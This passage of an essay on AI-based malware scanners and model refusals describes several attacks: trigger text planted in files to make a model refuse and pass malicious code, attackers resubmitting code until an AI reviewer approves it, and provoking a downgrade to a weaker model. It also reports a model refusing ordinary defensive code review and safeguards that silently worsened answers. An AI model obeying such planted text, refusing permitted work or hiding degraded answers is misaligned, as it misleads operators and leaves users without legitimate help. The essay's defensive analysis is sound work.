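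Recording "no verdict" doesn't help when the model gives an answer that is wrong or too vague to use. The operator also still has to decide whether to pass, block or escalate.

Logging which layer refused helps the operator decide what to try next. If the model declined, a clearer question may work. If the provider's filter blocked the answer, the same file will probably trigger it again, so the operator needs another service. If the operator's own filter blocked it, the operator can adjust that filter. Artificial Analysis's safety index similarly separates refusals by a provider's API from refusals by the model. Not every provider reports which kind occurred.

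The log should also include the date. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a test of how often the model's classifier blocks harmless academic questions, warns that the classifier runs on Anthropic's servers and can change while the model stays the same. A scanner that worked last month could therefore start refusing files even though its operator changed nothing. Operators can check for this by regularly scanning a known malicious file that contains trigger text.

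These details should go to the operator, not to whoever submitted the file. Pipeline Mag's *AI Code Reviewers Can Coach Attackers to Approval* (2026) describes an experiment in which attackers read an AI reviewer's comments, edited their code and resubmitted it until the reviewer approved it with the security hole still in it. They succeeded 20.8% of the time when the reviewer gave full explanations and 11.9% when it gave only a verdict. The experiment didn't involve refusals, but someone trying to trigger a guardrail could presumably use explanations in the same way.

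Detectors that don't use a language model should run whether or not the model answers, since planted trigger text doesn't affect them. Google Cloud recommends a similar arrangement for protecting AI agents, with fixed rules as the first layer and specialised guard models as the second.

Cohen also argues that text planted to manipulate a scanner is evidence against the file. In the invented example, 29% of the packages that caused refusals were malicious, which is enough to justify a closer look. But the text isn't proof, because legitimate security tools contain similar text, and an attacker may have planted it in someone else's project.

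Some developers may add trigger text to their own code to stop language models from explaining it. *Acoda* (2026) proposes this as one way to keep code private. In a small trial, two small models were asked to analyse ten code samples containing trigger text, three times each. Both models refused some of the requests, but fewer than half. If the practice spreads, trigger text will become weaker evidence of malice.

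### Falling back to a weaker model

A system can also let a different model answer. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards sent some requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and model distillation (training one model on another's outputs) to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Fortune (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 would answer "in most cases", so software that uses Fable still has to handle requests that get no answer.

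An attacker could probably provoke this downgrade, although this is an inference that no one cited here has tested. The Context (2026) reports a researcher's complaint that even asking for a code review triggered Fable 5's safeguards. If ordinary security vocabulary in a request can do that, the same vocabulary in a file might too. JFrog's test showed that text in a file can trigger Claude's guardrail, but didn't examine whether a weaker model then took over.

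A downgrade would help an attacker less than a refusal that the scanner treats as a pass. Suppose the stronger model catches 95% of malicious files and the weaker one catches 85%. Provoking the downgrade raises the attacker's chance of getting a file through from 5% to 15%. If the scanner passed every refused file, provoking a refusal would get the file through every time.

The weaker model also isn't necessarily easier to manipulate. Reco gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 nearly identical safety scores. An analyst would also learn more from an explanation by Opus than from an empty response by Fable. The downgrade probably matters most for difficult work, such as unscrambling complicated code.

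Operators should log which model answered and check the file again if the model changes unexpectedly. They can't do this if the provider hides the change. Anthropic first planned hidden limits on frontier model development for Fable 5. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that the boundary between such work and other AI research is very blurry. A researcher whose work fell under the limits would have received worse answers, with no refusal to investigate.

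An operator can also choose its own fallback model. Bianco recommends having another model ready in case the usual one refuses. This would have worked on JFrog's file, which several other models analysed successfully. A model that rarely refuses may also be more willing to follow planted instructions, so it is safer to give the fallback no tools and accept only a verdict from it.

### Verified access

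Checking who is asking can also reduce mistaken refusals. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and allow benign ones, such as incident response. They allow some requests in another category, "low-risk dual use", which includes scanning publicly accessible systems.

The remaining category, "high-risk dual use", includes penetration testing, in which a company pays someone to attack its systems to find weaknesses. A penetration tester and a criminal may make the same request, and the difference is whether the system's owner has given permission. Anthropic said in July that it expected to block such requests until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

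A user's claim to have permission is poor evidence of it. According to Convective's *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, Cisco Talos examined records of real attackers' prompts and found that, most of the time, the attacker simply claimed to have permission and the model complied. In the cyber-defence competition, by contrast, models refused students more often when the students truthfully said they had authorisation. A system would do better to check authorisation outside the conversation.

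Anthropic does this by offering versions of its models with fewer safeguards to approved organisations. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists the first recipients of Claude Mythos 5 as partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, the US government and approved biology researchers. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, uses the same underlying model as the generally available Fable 5.2. In its announcement, Anthropic invites organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for access to Mythos 5.2.

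OpenAI's equivalent for security work is Trusted Access for Cyber. Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI TAC Program and GPT-5.4-Cyber Signal a Governance Inflection Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded the programme in April and released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model for defensive security work. Anthropic also has a Cyber Verification Program, which covers Opus 4.8.

Approved users can get answers that others can't, but the answers may still be wrong. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet used OpenAI's and Anthropic's verification programmes to test ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 on six serious software vulnerabilities. Both models rarely produced a complete fix that left the software's other behaviour unchanged.

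Verified access may also do little against the trigger texts that malware authors have used so far. The Hades and GuardBreaker comments contain requests for help with weapons, not hacking. A security company approved to study exploits isn't necessarily approved to ask about nuclear weapons, so a filter for that subject could still block the file. To solve this, the provider would have to consider that the request came from the file, not the approved user.

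Verification has other drawbacks. Volunteers who maintain free software may find it harder to get approval than large companies, and approved accounts become more attractive to steal. Forrester also notes that Anthropic requires 30-day retention of all traffic on these models. A company investigating a breach might not want an outside provider to keep its evidence that long.

### Who should set the guardrails

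Bianco wants security teams to have "operational sovereignty", meaning the final say over what their AI systems may do. He says state-backed groups that lost access to leading commercial models moved to models they could run themselves, while defenders who rely on a commercial provider still face its restrictions.

Bianco wants each organisation to put guardrails in its own agent software, adapt them to the threats it faces and be able to lift particular ones temporarily with authorisation. That would let an agent read dangerous code while still preventing it from, say, deleting files.

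Veracode's *Why Restricting AI Code Security Tools Is the Wrong Answer* adds that Fable 5 costs more than comparable models but downgrades itself on the questions security teams need answered. Veracode sells security tools to those teams, so it has an interest in the dispute.

Willison (2026) quotes a related objection from the security researcher Katie Moussouris. In the tests that led to the export controls, Fable 5 refused to review code for security issues, but the researchers got useful results when they asked it to fix the code instead. Moussouris argues that this was ordinary defensive work, since defenders need to find a bug, fix it and test the fix. If she is right, a guardrail can't reliably block the dangerous part of this work while allowing the rest.

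Anthropic replies that searching a company's code for vulnerabilities could also be the first step in an attack. If any customer could switch off a guardrail, an attacker could sign up as a customer and do the same. A refusal hinders a security team's work, but much of the harm from misuse would be to people outside the company that removed the guardrail, which is a good reason not to leave the decision entirely to customers.

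There is also some tension in Bianco's argument. He says open models have closed most of the reasoning gap with the leading commercial ones. If so, defenders can use open models and have less need to control the commercial ones. If an important gap remains, the commercial guardrails may be keeping something valuable from attackers. That would strengthen the case for verified access, which gives defenders the better model without giving it to everyone. Bianco's advice to have a fallback ready makes sense either way.

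Removing refusals doesn't always produce better security work. *Beyond Refusal* compared ordinary open models with versions altered to refuse less. Both usually gave usable answers when asked to find and classify vulnerabilities, and the ordinary models did better on several simpler tasks. The comparison doesn't cover the separate filters that block answers in commercial services, which are a large part of Bianco's complaint.

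Providers could reasonably control whether a model helps with weapons or attacks, while operators control what their agents may access and what happens after a refusal. Providers would then have a duty to fix triggers that outsiders can exploit. Anthropic's proposed severity scale for jailbreaks doesn't encourage this, because it starts with how much new capability a technique gives an attacker. A text that only makes Claude refuse gives none, so it would get the lowest rating even if it disabled every malware scanner built on Claude. Anthropic invites researchers to report jailbreaks, and it could also invite reports of refusal triggers.

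### What a refusal reveals

A refusal can also contain useful information. CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes "Guardrail-Based Vulnerability Discovery", in which guardrails meant to stop models from helping attackers also help defenders find problems and act on them. If a model explains most of a program but refuses to discuss one part, that part may contain a vulnerability.

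To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a program has 10,000 functions, or small units of code, and 10 of them contain serious vulnerabilities. A model refuses to discuss 5 of those 10 and about 1% of the rest. Someone who asked about every function would get about 105 refusals, and roughly one in 21 would point to a serious vulnerability, compared with one in 1,000 functions overall. Checking only the refused functions would miss half the vulnerabilities but greatly narrow the search for the others. The refusals would quickly become less useful if the model refused to discuss more harmless functions.

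Anthropic's July policy for Fable 5 could have made some refusals especially revealing. The company aimed to block the model from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models couldn't find, while letting it find easier ones. If the classifier worked perfectly, a block would have suggested that the code contained an unusually well-hidden flaw. But the wide safety margin also blocked many harmless requests, which would have made a block a much less reliable sign of one. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, so a refusal to do so should now reveal less.

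Attackers can use the same method on any code they can read, including open-source software. They could list the functions that a guarded model refuses to discuss, then examine them with a model that doesn't refuse. Defenders can fix what they find, and they have an advantage with private code because outsiders usually can't see it. With open-source software, whoever looks first may have the advantage.

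A provider could hide this information by refusing all requests to look for vulnerabilities, whatever the code contains, but the model would then be useless for that work. An attacker can also interfere with the method by planting trigger text throughout a program, which can make the model refuse to discuss harmless functions as well as vulnerable ones. Defenders should therefore look for planted text before treating a refusal as a sign of a vulnerability.
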